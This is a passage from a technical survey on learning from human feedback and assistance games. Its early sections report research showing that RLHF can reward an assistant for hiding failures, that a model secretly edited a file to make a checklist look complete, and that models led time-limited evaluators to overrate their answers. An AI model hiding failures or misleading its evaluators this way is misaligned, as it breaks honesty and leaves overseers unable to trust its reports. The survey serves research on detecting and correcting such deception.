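With r = 0, the assistant benefits from hiding failures unless the person is certain that it is hiding them. With r = 5, it benefits as long as the person's suspicion is below one half. Stronger suspicion stops the assistant from hiding failures but can lead to overjustification. If the installation is unlikely to work, the assistant should stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up to a suspicious person. RLHF then trains the assistant to attempt the installation with full logging, to show that it has nothing to hide.

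On average, apparent value would equal true value if the person knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it. For example, they would value a silent log at 0 if they knew that the assistant always stopped after Python. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and a person who could do it would have little need for the log.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects cases in which evaluators were misled. In an early case, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave it positive feedback. In another, a language model made a checklist appear complete by editing a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge. In a 2024 experiment, language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate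 the models' answers and programs.

Training on human feedback can reduce deception or increase it, depending on the task. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures the false beliefs that models create in a conversation partner. In a task about nutrition, instruction-tuned models created up to 70% fewer false beliefs than their base versions. In a task about housing, where deception helped the model succeed, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters created 32% and 235% more, respectively, than their base versions. But the conversation partner was not the evaluator whose feedback had trained the model, so these results don't test Lang and colleagues' explanation.

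### Recovering the reward from mistaken judgements

A learner that knows the belief matrix can do better than ordinary RLHF. Unlimited comparisons reveal the apparent returns **B**G up to an added constant, and the learner must then recover G from them. Returns are usually sums of rewards for individual states, which leaves far fewer unknowns than if each trajectory's return could be unrelated to the others. With unrelated returns, recovering G would require at least as many possible observation sequences as state sequences, and there are rarely that many.

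Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each trajectory. Adding R′ to the rewards leaves every choice the same if **B**ΓR′ = 0. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine G up to a constant exactly when every such change also leaves all the returns the same (ΓR′ = 0), which is equivalent to ker **B** ∩ im Γ = {0}.

The NumPy example satisfies this condition whenever h is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose h = 0.4. The silent log appears to be worth 2, which is a weighted average of the values of stopping after Python and installing NumPy as well. To separate these values, the learner uses three logs that leave no doubt about what happened. Comparing an assistant that does nothing with one that tries to install NumPy without Python and fails shows that a failure lowers the value by 1. Adding 1 to the value of a failed attempt after Python therefore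 gives the value of stopping after Python, which is 0. If g is the value of having NumPy as well, then 0.4g + 0.6 × 0 = 2, so g = 5. The learner can now tell that quiet installation is best.

This works because a failure carries the same penalty with or without Python, but it also requires the learner's value for h to be about right. If the true value is 0.4, the learner still chooses correctly with any value below 0.5. At 0.5, it infers g = 4, and quiet installation and detailed logging look equally good. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when the return is identifiable, a small enough error in the belief matrix causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns.

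Their results assume unlimited comparisons, but the example indicates how a faint belief would increase the number needed. The learner divides by h to find g, so any error in the apparent value of the silent log is multiplied by 1/h. The number of comparisons needed for a given precision therefore grows as 1/h², which is about 6 at h = 0.4 and 625 at h = 0.04. A person who hardly ever imagines that NumPy was installed reveals little about how much they want it, just as a small revealing constant makes observations uninformative about a hidden state.

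Sometimes the ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the belief matrix exactly. In the graphics example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose a person who sees that log believes there is a 25% chance that errors were suppressed. If the learner raises the reward for success with suppression by 3 and lowers the reward for success without it by 1, the expected reward for the log stays the same, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. The learner could therefore conclude that the person likes having errors suppressed, and no comparison of logs would contradict it.

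Noise in what the person sees is less harmful than missing information. Lang and colleagues show that the return is identifiable if different mixtures of state sequences always produce different observations, there are as many observation sequences as state sequences, and the person updates by Bayes' rule without ruling out any possibility in advance. Under these conditions, the learner doesn't need to know what the person observed.

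### Modelling what evaluators believe

The learner can't infer the belief matrix from comparisons alone. If a silent log has an apparent value of 2, the person may value NumPy at 5 and believe there's a 40% chance it was installed, or value it at 10 and believe there's a 20% chance. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with irrational people, since the learner sees only the combined effect of beliefs and values. Asking the person what they think happened would help, if they can say.

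A full belief matrix is also enormous for any realistic task, and people don't think in probabilities over complete state sequences. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with *features*, such as whether a report is correct or neat. The person's return for a trajectory is the sum of its feature strengths, each weighted by how much the person values that feature. The person's feedback uses the same weights, but with the strengths they believe the features have. This also covers people who see everything but can't evaluate it, such as someone who reads a complete mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is valid.

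Suppose a person values correctness at 2 and neatness at 1, but can't check correctness and assumes that neat reports are correct and messy ones are not. They rate neat reports 3 and messy ones 0, so the learner can infer only that the two values add up to 3. Now they read a neat report from a source they distrust, and believe its correctness is only 0.2. They rate it 0.2 × 2 + 1 = 1.4. Their rating fell by 1.6 because believed correctness fell by 0.8, so correctness must be worth 2. The learner can work this out even if the person is wrong about all three reports, as long as it knows what they believed.

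Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity about returns. This holds whenever the person's beliefs vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur. It is therefore more useful to show evaluators a few reports that lead them to believe in different combinations of features than many reports that lead them to the same kind of belief.

Since nobody has a list of a real person's features, Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the belief model be exact. A model *covers* the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. A complete model that covers the true one can replace it when the learner infers returns. Lang and Forré show that a model covers the true one if a linear map can translate its features into the person's in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs about each observation.

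Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large pretrained networks. Interpretability researchers have already found linear maps from these representations to features people can understand. The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré leave testing it to later work. A test would need evidence about people's beliefs beyond their ratings, because a wrong belief paired with a wrong value can fit the ratings as well as the correct pair does.

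## Learning from reactions whose meaning is unknown

A person using the writing assistant may never rate a draft or compare two. They may scroll, tap the screen, close the window or rewrite a sentence. In a comparison, the learner can treat the chosen draft as probably better, but it may have no information about whether a tap is a good sign.

Xie, Langford and colleagues formulated this problem in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021). In each round, the learner sees a context x, such as a request, and chooses one of K actions. The person is then pleased (r = 1) or not (r = 0). Instead of r, the learner sees a *reaction vector* y, which can record anything from a gesture to brain activity. To find a policy that pleases the person as often as possible, the learner also needs a *decoder* ψ, which estimates r from y.

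### Why the learner needs two assumptions

Xie and colleagues assume *conditional independence*: the reaction depends only on whether the person is pleased, and not otherwise on the request or the draft. Suppose the person taps the screen with probability 0.8 when pleased and 0.3 when not, and the assistant doesn't know this. It can try reading a tap as approval, and score each policy by how much more often it gets taps than random choice does. Writing V(π) for the share of rounds in which policy π pleases the person, this score equals

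[V(π) − V(random)] · Δψ, with Δψ = E[ψ(y) | r = 1] − E[ψ(y) | r = 0].

Here Δψ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Because Δψ is the same for every policy, an imperfect decoder shrinks the differences between policies but doesn't change their order. The learner searches for the policy and decoder that together give the highest score.

If the assistant reads taps backwards, Δψ is −0.5, and policies worse than random choice get positive scores. Suppose there are two lengths, and exactly one suits each request. Random choice then pleases the person half the time. The best policy under the correct reading scores (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the worst policy under the backward reading, (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5). More data can't break this tie, because a person who wanted the opposite lengths and tapped mainly when displeased would produce the same taps.

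The learner therefore needs a second assumption, that it knows a "sufficiently bad" policy. If there are ten formats and only one suits each request, random choice pleases the person 10% of the time. The correct reading of the person's reactions can then score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the backward reading only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Xie and colleagues require the best correct score to exceed V(random), the rate at which random choice pleases the person, by some margin η. Random choice between two options can never meet this requirement. With two lengths, the assistant could instead occasionally deliver a blank draft, if it knows that blank drafts never please anyone.

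Without conditional independence, the blank draft doesn't help. Suppose the person scrolls through every long draft but no short or blank ones, whether or not they like them. The assistant will take scrolling as approval and always write long drafts, even for someone who always wants short ones. No decoder can correct this, because the reaction depends only on the draft's length. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) uses a reaction of this kind to show that learning is impossible without some assumption about where reactions come from.

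A learner can also fail if it first sorts the reactions into groups and then works out which group means approval. Xie and colleagues describe ten environments in which the learner names a handwritten digit and sees another digit as the reaction. In each environment, a different digit signals a correct answer, and the other nine signal a wrong one. When the learner guesses at random, all ten digits appear equally often in every environment, so it can't tell from the reactions alone which digit signals a correct answer. It can find out by checking which digit it can make appear more often through its choice of answers.

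The algorithm alternates between random actions and the best policy found so far. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret over T rounds grows as K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/Δψ, plus a warm-up of about 2K²/η² rounds. For the ten formats, η is 0.35, so the warm-up takes about 1,600 rounds. In a test with 60,000 handwritten digits, the reaction was a picture of a 1 after a correct answer and a picture of a 0 after a wrong answer. The learner reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a learner given the rewards directly.

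### Predicting the action from the reaction

People don't all express approval in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

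Some later methods relax conditional independence. The 2022 method of Xie and colleagues lets the reaction depend on the action as well as the reward, and learns a separate decoder for each action. This would help if the person scrolled faster through long drafts they disliked. Maghakian and colleagues let the reaction depend on the person, but assume that the way each person reacts does not vary with the content. They regard arbitrary dependence on both the person and the content as intractable. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps conditional independence and enforces it through the decoder's training objective.

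Their method, called *inverse kinematics*, uses the context and the person's reaction to predict which action the learner took. If the person's reaction depends only on whether the action pleased them, it can help predict the action only by revealing whether they were pleased.

Suppose the assistant picks one of five formats at random. The right one pleases the person with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities:

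| | Right format | Each wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pleasing the person | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the assistant used it, if the reaction signals approval | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Chance that the assistant used it, if the reaction signals disapproval | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Approval points to one format as the one the learner used, whereas disapproval leaves four about equally likely. The learner can therefore infer that a reaction means approval when the reaction makes the format used highly predictable. With only two formats, disapproval would point to the wrong format as clearly as approval points to the right one, so the learner again could not tell which reaction meant approval.

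*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a reward estimate. In the example, the estimate is 1 if the predicted probability of the format used is at least 0.69, and 0 otherwise. It is always correct for the right format, but too low when a wrong format happens to please the person. Because the estimate is never too high and is exact for the best action, the policy that maximises it is also the best policy.

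A sharp threshold makes the estimate fragile, since it drops from 1 to 0 when the predicted probability falls from 0.69 to 0.68. Zhang and colleagues replace the threshold with a ramp that rises from 0 at 0.48 to 1 at 0.69, so a probability of 0.68 gives an estimate of 0.94. They prove that regret with the ramp grows as T^(2/3), the first such guarantee for personalised reactions. In their digit experiments, the ramp improved accuracy from 73% to 76% for one algorithm and from 89% to 90% for another, but results varied by four or five points across only four runs.

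The guarantee requires more than rare approval. If F is the sum of all K formats' chances of pleasing the person, F must be below K/2, and the best format's chance divided by F must exceed 1/(K − F). The example satisfies this second condition, since 0.69 is above 0.27. The reaction must also reveal without error whether the person was pleased. Clicks with probability 0.6 for the right format and 0.4 for the others don't do this. Even if we count the click itself as the reward, they fail the second condition, since with ten formats 0.14 is below 0.17, and adding more formats never reverses the inequality. If the learner were programmed to treat a click as a good sign, it could compare two formats with about 65 such clicks.

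Dislike can be as rare as approval. Maghakian and colleagues tested their method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The two-state version, which assumes that people are either pleased or not, increased dislikes by 34% compared with a reward that engineers had designed by hand. People ignore most images, so strong dislike is as rare as strong approval, and both help predict which image the system showed. Adding a third state for dissatisfaction, with the dislike button as a known bad sign, brought the results level with the hand-designed reward, so knowing what even one reaction means can prevent a serious mistake.

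### One reaction after several steps

A person may react only at the end of a conversation in which the assistant has asked questions and looked things up. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend the method to episodes of H steps with visible states and a single reaction at the end. The reward depends on the context, the final state and the final action. Given the context, the final state and whether the person is pleased, the reaction depends on nothing else. The learner works in three stages:

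1. It finds out which final states it can reach. For each one, it gives itself an artificial reward of 1 for getting there and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that does so. It drops states that even this policy rarely reaches, because they hardly affect the total reward.
2. It returns to each remaining state many times, takes a random final action, and records the reaction. From these records it learns to predict the action from the context and the reaction.
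3. It turns the predictions into reward estimates with the ramp, then trains a policy on these estimates.

In the multi-step problem, the learner can also reach final states where every action is equally good or bad, for example after the assistant has misunderstood the request completely. The reaction then carries no information about the action, and all K actions remain equally likely. When the predictions are close to uniform, the learner uses a fixed reward c for that state, and it moves gradually from c to the ramp as the predictions become less uniform. The learner needs c to decide whether the state is worth reaching but can't infer it from reactions in that state, so the designer has to supply it.

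With S states, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

T^(3/4) S^(1/2) K^(1/4) H^(1/4) L^(1/2) + √(TSKH · R),

up to logarithms. L measures how sharply the reward estimate can change with the predictions, and R is the error of the regression method that learns from the estimates. For a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for the single-step T^(2/3). Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra exploration needed to reach each final state, and leave open whether a better rate is possible.

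The first test of the algorithm used an artificial problem with three steps and five actions, where the best final action had a 0.9 chance of success and the others 0.1. The reaction was equal to the reward in 70% of episodes and reversed in the other 30%. After 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the average reward was close to 0.7, and the best possible was 0.729. The theory doesn't explain this success, because for these values the first term of the bound is about 66,000, more than the number of episodes.

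The second test used about 3,700 restaurant and cinema bookings, each with one clarifying question before the final booking. A language model wrote the incorrect options. The average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. Both tests fit the assumption that one final outcome determines whether the person is pleased. The theory also assumes that the context doesn't affect how the conversation moves between states, which is doubtful if different people answer the same question differently.

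### What an edit reveals

The assistant can learn much more when the person rewrites part of a draft than when they choose between two drafts, which gives at most one bit of information. Suppose a draft has 20 yes-or-no features and the person dislikes five of them. If they correct all five and leave the rest alone, the assistant learns that those five were wrong and the other fifteen were right. But someone in a hurry might correct only two of the five, and the assistant could then mistake the other three for features they liked.

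*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that learns from users' edits without retraining the language model. After each substantial edit, the model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new request, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier requests, combines them, and adds the result to the prompt.

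They tested it over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user wanted different styles for different sources, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews, and CIPHER wasn't told the source. The cost was the number of words or word fragments the user inserted, deleted or replaced:

| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
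| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Model told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER reduced edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, about 37% and 78% of the reduction achieved by a model given the true preference. Methods that learned one preference for all requests did worse on summaries than no learning. In a small trial, three people each edited 20 outputs, and their total edits averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the model given the preference. The researchers had told them which preference to apply, so the trial didn't test whether CIPHER could learn the participants' own preferences.

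CIPHER can learn from so few edits because the language model already contains a lot of information about why people edit text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a learner can use edits when it has to adjust the model itself. An edit provides three kinds of data: an example of a better draft, a comparison between the edited draft and the original, and a penalty that depends on how much the person changed.

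Their theory needs a response model for editing. Suppose the best KL-regularised policy would write a short draft four times as often as a long one for some request. They assume that the person is then four times as likely to turn the long draft into the short one as to do the reverse. From this *balance equation* they derive that pairs of original and edited drafts follow the Bradley–Terry model, with lower expected editing cost in place of higher reward. A draft that people leave alone therefore counts as good, even if they had given up on it.

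Each kind of data has a different weakness. A learner that imitates the edited drafts keeps any flaws the person didn't fix. If every edit has at least an 80% chance of producing the ideal draft, imitation removes at least 80% of the distance between the original policy and the best one. If that chance is only 10%, the guarantee drops to 10%, and collecting more edits doesn't remove the remaining distance. Using DPO to learn from the comparisons avoids this limit but requires good coverage, and its bound contains the same kind of exponential factor as other Bradley–Terry guarantees. Learning from costs works best when the cost is a simple function of the draft and the data cover the best policy well.

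Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on similar summary and email tasks, with 20,000 and 10,000 recorded edits from a simulated user. A thorough editor applied every preference, while a partial editor applied only some of them each time. The thorough editor then edited 200 new drafts from each trained model. The average cost, relative to the length of the draft, was:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
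|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation helped much more with summaries when the training edits were thorough. The theory doesn't explain why DPO then made summaries worse than they were without training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves, and Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repeated text.

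The last row shows how a learner can adapt from few interactions after training on many. The learner treats the three trained models as options, tries each, and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. Over 200 drafts, this approach never did much worse than the best method in any column, although training on both losses together had almost the same worst-case gap. With only three options to compare, the learner doesn't need to work out what each edit means.

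## Learning by assisting a person who acts

Besides judging an assistant's work, people do part of the job themselves, and what they do can show what they want. Suppose a person starts each document and the assistant finishes it. The person writes either a heading, worth 0.1, or a full first paragraph, worth 0.3. The assistant then produces a short or a long version, which adds 0.7 if the person wants that length and nothing otherwise. The person wants each length half the time.

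Someone who thinks only about their own contribution always writes the paragraph, so the assistant has to guess the length, and the combined score of the two averages 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. If the person writes a heading when they want a short version and a paragraph when they want a long one, their own contribution falls to 0.2, but the assistant can always choose correctly, so the combined score rises to 0.9. The opposite convention works equally well. But if the person follows one and the assistant expects the other, the assistant always chooses wrong and the combined score is 0.2.

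This is an *assistance game*. The person and the assistant share a reward, but only the person knows the part of it that varies, θ, which here is the length they want. The person's actions earn reward and also give the assistant information about θ. Two of the first mathematical descriptions of the problem came from Fern and colleagues (2014), who studied assistants that don't know a person's goal, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the person's behaviour is fixed and known, the assistant faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ. The behaviour is usually neither fixed nor known, so every guarantee depends on what the assistant can assume about it.

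### Learning from corrections

A person can save effort by correcting the assistant only when it does badly. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) bounds how many such corrections are needed. The assistant faces a sequence of tasks, each with reward θ + R. It knows R, which is specific to the task, such as the length limit on a particular form. It doesn't know θ, which represents the person's lasting tastes and is the same in every task. The assistant proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's reward is more than ε below that of the best policy, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy.

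Suppose θ consists of d weights between −1 and 1. The assistant keeps an ellipsoid of weight vectors that contains θ, and acts as if its centre c were correct. Let x be the features of the assistant's choice and x\* those of the person's correction, scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. After a mistake, we know that

(θ + R) · (x\* − x) > ε and (c + R) · (x\* − x) ≤ 0.

The second inequality holds because the assistant chose x as the best option under c. Subtracting it from the first gives (θ − c) · (x\* − x) > ε, so θ lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The assistant discards the other half and encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one. With 10 weights, that is a reduction of at least 4.4%. No cut removes weights that are within ε/2 of θ in every coordinate, so the volume can't shrink forever.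 The total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε).

For d = 10, this is about 1,070 mistakes at ε = 0.1 and 1,570 at ε = 0.01, regardless of the number of tasks or the number of options in each. Amin and colleagues also prove that if the tasks come in the worst possible order, any method must make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

An assistant can stop making mistakes without having identified θ. If every task is the same, it can avoid further mistakes by copying the first correction, but it learns nothing more about the person. It is guaranteed to know θ to within ε only when no possible task could cause another mistake.

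The assistant identifies θ much faster if it designs the tasks, as it did when it could choose the environments. It can ask the person to choose, in every state, between staying there and moving to a reference state with reward zero. By adjusting R, it finds where the person switches from one option to the other, and each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. Seven demonstrations are enough to find each reward to within 0.01, although with 1,000 states each demonstration consists of 1,000 decisions.

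These counts assume that a correction shows how often the best policy visits each state. A person is more likely to show a single trajectory, which depends partly on chance. The assistant then has to collect a batch of corrections before each cut, and the bound on mistakes gains a factor of 1/ε². The person also has to start from the step where the assistant went wrong, because a fresh attempt might never reach it.

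The theory requires the person to notice every loss above ε and to give optimal corrections. A single bad correction could permanently remove θ from the ellipsoid.

### Handing over risky decisions

Corrections don't help if a mistake can't be undone. For example, an assistant that handles someone's letters might permanently lose them a client by sending the wrong letter. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state like this a *trap* if entering it lowers the reward from then on. If one of two actions leads to a trap and the learner has no way to tell which, no algorithm can reliably avoid it. In Kosoy's model, the learner can therefore hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does.

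The advisor only has to never enter a trap and have at least some probability p of taking a long-run optimal action. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. From time to time it picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still in the set. If so, the action is safe, provided the set contains the true hypothesis. Otherwise, the learner delegates to the advisor.

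With discount factor γ, roughly the next τ = 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. Regret grows at most as τ^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows at most as about τ^(1/4). For τ = 1,000,000, the bounds are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring other factors. Both bounds also grow as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 10 hypotheses, four actions and p = 0.1, the worst-case regret bound is uninformative until τ exceeds about 32 million, even if its unspecified constant is only 1.

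Kosoy's learner knows the reward and uses the advisor only to learn which actions are safe and how the environment works. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a harder version, in which only the advisor knows the environment and the reward. Its guarantee requires a more capable advisor, one more likely to take the best action than any other action, because the learner must infer from the advisor's choices what is good as well as what is safe.

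### Helping someone who is still finding out what they like

People often discover their preferences by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. Suppose the options are formats for a draft. In each round, the person requests a format, the assistant delivers the draft in that format or another one, and the person finds out whether they like it. The assistant sees every request but never whether the person liked the result.

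An assistant can easily help a person who already knows their favourite format but makes random mistakes when requesting it. The assistant delivers whichever format the person has requested most often, and its total expected regret stays bounded however long this continues. Suppose the person likes drafts in one format with probability 0.6 and in another with probability 0.4. If they request the better format 90% of the time, the assistant loses at most 0.5 likes in total on average, and if they request it 60% of the time, at most about 10. A learner that sees the likes but has to find the best format itself has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of drafts.

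The same assistant can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose the person knows that they like half of all drafts in their usual format, and tries a new format that they would like 60% of the time. The first draft in the new format disappoints them with probability 0.4. If it does, and they always request the format with the best record, they go back to the usual one and never request the new one again. An assistant that delivers the most requested format, settling ties in favour of the latest request, won't try it either. From then on, the person likes 0.1 fewer drafts per draft delivered, on average, than they would with the new format.

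The assistant can prevent this by exploring on the person's behalf. It keeps delivering every format, but less and less often, and otherwise delivers the one requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then approaches zero, as long as the person requests the format with the best record more often than any other. The person's requests can be noisy and the person can be too reluctant to experiment, but the requests must still reflect what the person has experienced.

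### Why a better learner can be harder to help

In the simple "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy, a person requests the same format again after a good draft and switches at random after a bad one. This works poorly for a person on their own. If they like drafts in one format with probability 0.6 and in another with probability 0.4, they choose the worse format 40% of the time, however long they continue. But an assistant can tell from each request whether they liked the last draft. It can therefore run the best bandit algorithm as if it saw the likes itself, and Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret matches the best possible in an ordinary bandit with yes-or-no rewards.

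A person who chooses more sensibly reveals less to an assistant. Suppose they have liked 8 of 10 short drafts and 3 of 10 long ones. They will request a short draft next whether or not they like the latest draft, so the assistant cannot tell from the request whether they liked it. Ignoring a single piece of bad luck helps someone working alone, but it deprives an assistant of useful information.

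An information bound makes this precise. If the assistant picks a suboptimal option with probability at most f, the person's requests must contain at least

(1 − f) · log₂ M − 1

bits of information about which of the M options is best. For f = 0.1, that is 0.8 bits with 4 options and 2.6 bits with 16. The requests can't contain this information unless the pair has tried enough of the options, so an assistant that always delivers its current best guess may never receive it.

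Chan and colleagues tested assistance in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each of several simulated people. Training used the simulated rewards, but the assistant could not see them during play. The table gives the average change in total reward compared with no assistance. The last column is for an assistant built on the false assumption that the person already knew what they wanted but sometimes made mistakes.

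| How the person learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the best so far, sometimes a random option | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human behaviour | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, nearly optimal alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person who used win-stay, lose-shift gained most from assistance. Their assisted regret was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss in the last row to imperfect training, since the assistant could have avoided it by delivering exactly what the person requested. Across 12 versions of these strategies, assisted regret was lower when the first five requests contained more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

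Training an assistant on the wrong model of how a person learns could also do harm. An assistant trained for the person in the first row helped all four suboptimal learners, but one trained for the Gittins strategy reduced the reward of five of the six kinds of people tested, including one who already knew their favourite. All of these people were simulated, so the experiments don't show which strategy best describes real people.

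### Learning a convention together

In the assistive bandit, the person's strategy is given. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, design algorithms for both sides. Before the game starts, nature fixes a sequence of preferences θ₁, …, θ_T, each drawn in any way from N possibilities. Each round then has three steps:

1. The person sees θₜ and takes one of M_H actions.
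2. The assistant sees the action but not θₜ, and responds with one of M_A actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and both see it.

The person's policy π_H assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy π_A assigns a response to each of the person's actions. The *assistance regret* compares the pair's total reward with a share c of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences:

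Regret(T) = c · max Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − (total reward earned).

The maximum is over all M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. With 20 preferences and 10 actions on each side, that is 10³⁰ pairs, too many to compare one by one.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs an action by the person with a response, and each action can appear only once. Given a menu, a person with preference θ picks the item they like best, so the value of a menu S is

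V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ) over the items (a_H, a_A) in S.

This removes the person's policy from the search. The function is also *submodular*, which means an item adds less value to a larger menu than to a smaller one. In the opening example, the item "heading, then short version" is worth 0.45 on average when added to an empty menu, since it gives 0.8 to a person who wants a short version and 0.1 to one who wants a long one. Adding it to a menu that already contains "paragraph, then long version" raises the average from 0.65 to 0.9, a gain of only 0.25.

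Efficient methods for maximising submodular functions already exist. The one used here, from Salem and colleagues (2024), first allows menus with fractions of items, so that standard online optimisation can solve the problem, and then draws a real menu at random from the fractional one. The random draw loses some value. Suppose any one of ten items, each for a different action, would fully satisfy a certain preference, and the fractional menu contains a tenth of each. The preference counts as satisfied in the fractional problem, but if the real menu includes each item independently with probability 0.1, it contains none of them with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. This probability approaches 1/e ≈ 0.37 with more items and smaller fractions. The real menu therefore keeps, on average, at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 of the fractional value, which is why the guarantees use c = 1 − 1/e.

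### Coordinating without a central planner

A planner who chose both policies could achieve regret of order M_H√(T log M_A) for this c. Without a planner, the person has to plan, because they see the preferences. They privately run the planner's algorithm and follow the policy it chooses for them. The assistant knows nothing about the plan and learns by trial and error which response to each action earns the most reward.

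The assistant has to relearn its responses whenever the plan changes. The pair's regret is therefore at most the planner's regret plus the assistant's *tracking regret*, which compares its rewards with those of a policy that changes as often as the plan does. A further small term allows for the chance that the plan changes unusually often. For a plan with p different stages, the tracking regret is at most of order

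M_H · √(M_A T p · log(M_A T)).

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues modify the planner's algorithm so that p grows only as √T, apart from other factors. Substituting this gives √(T · √T) = T^(3/4), and the full bound is of order

M_H^(5/4) M_A^(3/4) T^(3/4) log(M_A T) + M_A M_H √T.

The result requires the person to change little and the assistant to adapt quickly. If both kept changing, neither would have anything steady to learn from.

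A code agreed in advance reduces the growth in T to √T, the best possible rate, up to logarithms. The code consists of a random sequence of actions that serves as an alarm, and a way to spell out any assistant policy as a sequence of the person's actions. When the plan changes, the person performs the alarm sequence, then spells out the new policy. With two actions on each side and a million rounds, this takes 42 rounds, 40 of them for the alarm. The alarm is this long so that the chance of the assistant mistaking ordinary behaviour for it during the whole game is at most one in a million.

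Neither guarantee covers a small number of interactions. In the opening example, where each side has two actions, the first bound on the loss per round falls below 1 only after about 25 million rounds, and the second after about half a million, ignoring constants. If the person kept to one convention, the assistant would see a reward of 0.8 or 0.1 after a heading and 1 or 0.3 after a paragraph, so it would learn the convention after at most one wrong try for each. The bounds are large because they allow any sequence of preferences and any reward function while both sides are still changing their behaviour.

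### What limits joint learning

A pair can earn a share 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best total without learning to communicate. In the opening example, the best convention earns 0.9 per round, and 63% of this is 0.57. A pair that ignores signals earns 0.65, so it has no regret by this standard.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that efficient algorithms can't guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e. Suppose the person has k buttons that serve only as signals, and the assistant has many formats, each of which suits some of the person's requests. The assistant must choose a format for each button so that the k formats together suit as many requests as possible. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and Feige proved in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. The same limit applies to learning. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm (RP = NP), no algorithm with polynomial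 running time per round can, for any larger share, keep regret polynomial in N, M_H and M_A and growing as a power of T below 1.

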